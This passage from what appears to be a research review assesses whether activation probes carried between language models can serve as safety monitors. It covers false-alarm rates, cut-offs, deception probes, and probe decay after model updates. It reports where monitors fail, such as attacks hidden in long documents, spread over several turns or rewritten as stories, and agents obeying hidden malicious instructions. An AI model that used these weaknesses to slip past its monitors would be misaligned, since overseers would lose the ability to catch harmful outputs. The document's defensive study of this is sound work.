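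The type of map probably mattered as well. The researcher used maps of limited rank, which can pass on only a fixed number of patterns. Between the Llama models, the sports probe scored near 50% with four patterns and improved little up to 32, but reached 97% with 128. A map that kept only the strongest patterns would therefore lose the information about sports. From Gemma to Qwen, however, allowing up to 256 patterns did not help with sentiment or toxic text, so limited rank cannot be the whole explanation.

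Finally, Sadeghi and Becker scored the probes by AUROC, while the smaller experiment used accuracy, which also falls when only the cut-off is misplaced. Refitting the map on the task's own texts should largely correct a misplaced cut-off, but on sports news it lowered accuracy from 71% to 50%. The researcher could not explain the drop. It may mean that the maps were unstable.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Running Sadeghi and Becker's procedure on the smaller Gemma and Qwen models, and measuring both AUROC and accuracy, would separate the effect of the models from the effect of the method.

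## Would a probe carried over from another model be a reliable monitor?

A probe carried over from another model is not yet reliable enough to raise alarms on its own, though it could select, with little compute, which conversations to check more closely. Carried probes often keep most of their AUROC, but a high AUROC doesn't show that a probe will work at the single cut-off a monitor has to use.

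Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones, and a probe has 60% recall at a 10% false positive rate. It catches 600 of the harmful conversations. It also flags 10% of the other 999,000, which makes 99,900 false alarms, so only about one flagged conversation in 168 is harmful. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. These rates are realistic for a carried probe, since Bakker and Louizos's transferred safety probes caught 53 to 64% of unsafe replies at that false positive rate. A probe made on the target model itself might catch 820 instead of 600, but the 99,900 false alarms would remain. Only a much stricter cut-off would reduce them, and that would lower recall too.

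False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same conversation repeatedly. If each of n independent checks has a false positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per check, the chance is about 40% over ten checks.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a probe that had a high AUROC but was useless as an alarm. The probe monitored an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B and predicted, with an AUROC of 0.92, whether the agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. Gao ran each test case ten times and set the cut-off for a 5% false alarm rate per case. At that cut-off, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other monitors, with cut-offs meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 19% and 20%. Thirty-eight cases is a small sample, but in general a probe can rank most examples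 correctly and still fail among the highest scores, where a strict cut-off has to be.

### What a deployed probe has to withstand

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, none with a long context, and tested them on several kinds of prompt that the training data did not cover. When choosing cut-offs, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

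The table gives error rates for two of their probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when they prompted it to classify the same text.

| Test prompts | Error | Linear probe, averaged over tokens (%) | Rolling-window probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Benign security questions | False alarms | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long benign prompts | False alarms | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
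| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens scores +10 per token, and the 899,950 tokens of computer code around it score −1 each. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 for the code alone. The rolling-window probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest. The surrounding text can't dilute that score, but a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. A related probe that kept the highest single-token scores flagged 44% of the long benign prompts.

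Poor training may explain some of the linear probe's errors. On public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression. But a more complex probe that used attention across the whole prompt also missed 88% of the long attacks, so averaging over long text is a real weakness.

The transfer experiments between model families mostly used short texts. A probe carried over from another model could therefore pass all of these tests and still miss nearly every attack hidden in a long document. The map or anchors may add further errors on long documents, since researchers also fit the map and choose the anchors using short texts.

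Kramár and colleagues got their best results from a cascade, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. A carried probe could serve as the first stage of a similar cascade. In the example above, the second classifier would process only the 100,500 flagged conversations instead of a million. If it wrongly flagged 0.3% of the benign ones, as Flash did with ordinary prompts, about 300 false alarms would remain. If most of the benign conversations flagged by the probe were questions about security, where Flash's error rate was 14%, about 14,000 would remain. In either case, the 400 harmful conversations that the probe missed would never reach the second classifier.

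### Deception or prompt length?

A carried probe can also score well on a test without detecting the concept it is named after. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports a deception probe that transfers between three small models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Nyoma asked each model 24 factual questions plainly, then again with instructions to play a game of fiction in which the true answer is wrong. Nyoma converted each activation to its cosine similarities to those of 48 neutral anchor prompts. Probes fitted on one model separated honest answers from lies in the other two with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98, averaging 0.93.

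Prompt length is a confound because the prompts that led to lies were longer than the plain questions for a reason unrelated to deception. If every honest prompt had 43 tokens and every lying prompt had 73, a probe that measured only length would have an AUROC of 1.

Nyoma tested this by padding the honest prompts with meaningless filler until the lengths matched. The AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 for probes transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, but fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 for the probe transferred from Qwen to Phi-3. A probe that measured only length should have fallen to 0.5, because the prompts no longer differed in length. An AUROC near 0 means almost every padded honest prompt scored as more deceptive than almost every lie. The filler must therefore have shifted Phi-3's activations further along the probe's direction than lying did. Nyoma also found that Phi-3 was unusually sensitive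 to the padding, and treats the result as unresolved. The original 0.96 may have depended on length, or the padding may have broken a probe that worked. In either case, a probe that scores filler as more deceptive than lies is not a reliable monitor.

Nyoma also varied how the models were led to lie. Some probes were trained on the fiction game and tested on a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Others were trained on the bluffing game and tested on the fiction game. When both the game and the model changed between training and testing, the average AUROC was 0.82, so the exact wording of one template can't be the whole explanation. But both games instruct the model to say something false, and the probe may detect that instruction, which would be absent from the prompt of a model that lied on its own initiative.

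A stricter test would use prompts of the same length and form, some leading to a true answer and others to a lie, and would read activations only from the answer. It would also include a classifier given only the text, like the question-only classifiers Kazei used for correctness. If that classifier did as well as the probe, the test would provide no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the wording.

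### When the monitored model changes

Developers often update a model after fitting a probe to monitor it. The old probe then has to work on a slightly different model, which should be easier than working on one from another family. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether four kinds of probe still worked after updates to instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

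Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm to the probes. Only 1.9% of them lost 0.05 or more in AUROC, and none fell below 0.70. After Duan fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 and 14% fell below 0.70. When the models were quantised before fine-tuning, 54% lost at least 0.05.

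The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The table covers all the updates, including quantisation.

| Probe | Lost at least 0.05 of AUROC (%) | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1 | −0.089 | −6.7 |
| Harmful prompts | 35.9 | −0.024 | −10.0 |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0 | −0.014 | −11.7 |
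| "Refusal-compliance" | 7.9 | −0.005 | −3.3 |

The AUROC of the probes for harmful prompts fell little, but their recall at a strict cut-off fell by 10 points. The personal-information probes may have done worst partly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handle such information. The "refusal-compliance" probe was trained to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, so its stability does not mean that a direction for refusal itself would survive fine-tuning.

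New probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models' activations still contained the information. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels, which fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones so that the old probe can be used on them. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 damaged probes. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the probe's AUROC above 0.70, but the personal-information probes returned to about their original AUROC of 0.855.

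A probe's cut-off can fail even after its AUROC is repaired. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a cut-off for 1% false positives on one version of a model and kept it for the next. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and at least halved in one, though AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. When the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced the base version, the rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. Between two versions of the tuned model, recall instead fell from 74% to 37%, which is harder to notice because the operator would only see fewer alarms.

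Duan's kind of repair did not reliably correct the cut-off. When Shire and Kim fitted unrestricted linear maps on benign prompts, the false positive rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With rotations, it was off by that much in 13. Choosing a new cut-off from 1,000 benign prompts brought the rate to within a few per cent of its target in all nine cases where they measured this, but it could not improve the probe's ranking. In the Mistral example, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the correction.

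A probe carried between model families should need at least as much correction as one carried between versions of the same model, since models from different families differ far more.

### What fine-tuned descendants inherit

Some truth-related structure survives fine-tuning. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to each attention head in several models and scored the head by how accurately its probe distinguished answers that fit a given context from made-up ones. They compared Vicuna-7B, a tuned version of LLaMA-2, with two LLaVA models that other developers had built from it by adding image input. They also compared Qwen2.5-7B with its descendants.

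Within each of these lineages, the scores of corresponding heads correlated at 0.77 to 0.98. When the researchers used different datasets for Vicuna and its descendants, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were only 0.04 to 0.08. The attention heads' weights followed the same pattern, differing on average by about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants and by 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

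The result for Mistral is weak evidence that the families represent truth differently. Neither heads nor coordinates correspond by position across unrelated models, so Mistral could have equivalent heads in other positions, which this comparison would miss. The high correlations within a lineage concern which heads are informative, and do not show that the same probe weights work in both models.

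Choi and colleagues strengthened the output of high-scoring heads in the descendants, and choosing those heads by the original model's scores reduced errors about as much as choosing them by the descendants' own scores. Someone monitoring a fine-tuned model for made-up answers can therefore reasonably start from the original model's most informative heads. Relying on the original model would be riskier for refusal, because Du and colleagues found that tuning changed the refusal direction much more than the truth direction.

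### Fitting a new probe

The obvious alternative is to fit a new probe on the target model, which for many monitors requires no new labels. For example, whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on which model receives it. Anyone who has the texts and labels used to train the source probe can run the same texts through the target model and fit a new probe, so carrying the old one over saves only a little computing time.

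Transfer is more useful when someone has the source probe but not its data, perhaps because the texts are private conversations or dangerous instructions. It can also help when the labels depend on what the target model does, such as whether its answer is correct or whether it is lying, because researchers have to make those labels again for every model. Labeling is easy for trivia questions with an answer key but takes much more work for deception, where the evidence for transfer is also weakest.

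Training an adapter for each model is a compromise between carrying a probe over and training a new one. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) built ACT-ViT, a detector of wrong answers. It passes activations from many layers and tokens at once through a linear adapter specific to the model, then through a network shared by all the models. To test it on a new model, they trained the shared network on two of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and trained only the adapter on labelled answers from the third. ACT-ViT beat ordinary probes in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and its AUROC was 2.1 points higher (on a scale of 100) on average across all 15.

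Little of that gain came from training on the other models. A version of ACT-ViT trained from scratch on a single model and dataset scored only about 0.3 points lower on average, so the advantage over ordinary probes came mostly from using more of the activations.

Pretraining seems to matter more when labels are scarce. In one test on Mistral-7B, ACT-ViT with 1,000 labelled answers did better than an ordinary probe with 10,000. But the shared network and Mistral's adapter had already been trained on Mistral's answers to other datasets, so the test measured adaptation to a new task, not a new model. ACT-ViT's scores also depend on whether the training and test data can share questions. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition (2026)* reports that, on one dataset, ACT-ViT's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.87 to 0.83 when different answers to the same question could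 no longer appear in both.

ACT-ViT takes about 10 microseconds to judge an answer, but it needs much more input per answer than a linear probe. *ActMap* (2026) puts that input at 6.25 MiB for a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. A single activation from such a model is about 8 KiB at the same precision. Training three copies of ACT-ViT took between 1.4 minutes and more than three hours of GPU time, depending on the dataset, not counting the search for good settings.

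A text classifier avoids the transfer problem because it reads the conversation instead of the activations, so it works on any model, including those whose weights are secret. But Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a language model as the classifier costs more than 10,000 times as much as running their probes on the same prompts. For content that is visible in the text, a carried-over probe is therefore mainly a way to save money. For instance, Bakker and Louizos's safety labels came from a text classifier, Llama Guard, so their probes were cheap approximations of a monitor that already worked on every model.

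Carrying a probe over makes most sense when there is too much traffic for a text classifier to process and either the source's training data is unavailable or the target's own behaviour is expensive to label. Even then, someone has to label a few examples from the target to test the probe. With 100 harmful examples, an estimated recall of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But 100 positive and 100 negative examples are also enough to compute a new difference in means, as Kim and Han did. The carried probe should therefore be chosen only if it does better than a new one made from the same small sample, with some examples held back to compare them.

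### Checks before use

The cut-off should come from benign conversations that the target model has processed, and these should resemble the traffic it will receive. Gao gives the minimum number. If a share α of benign conversations scores above some cut-off, the chance that m independent ones all score below it is (1 − α)ᵐ. For that chance to be at most 5%, m must satisfy

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

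This requires at least 59 benign conversations for a false positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At these minimum sizes, the cut-off has to be the highest benign score in the sample, where recall may be very low. A larger sample allows a lower cut-off with the same confidence. Several excerpts from one conversation do not count as independent examples.

At that cut-off, the operator should then check:

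- recall on labelled examples from the target model, reported separately for long documents, conversations with several turns, and known attacks;
- false alarms per conversation, if the monitor checks each one more than once;
- scores on harmful and benign texts matched for length, topic and format;
- the performance of a text-only classifier on the same examples, and of a probe fitted directly to the target.

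After each update to the model's weights, the operator can rerun the stored benign conversations and adjust the cut-off without any new labels. Results from Gao and from Shire and Kim suggest doing this even if AUROC has not changed. But benign conversations cannot show whether the probe still catches harmful ones, so the operator also has to keep a labelled set of harmful conversations and rerun it after each update.
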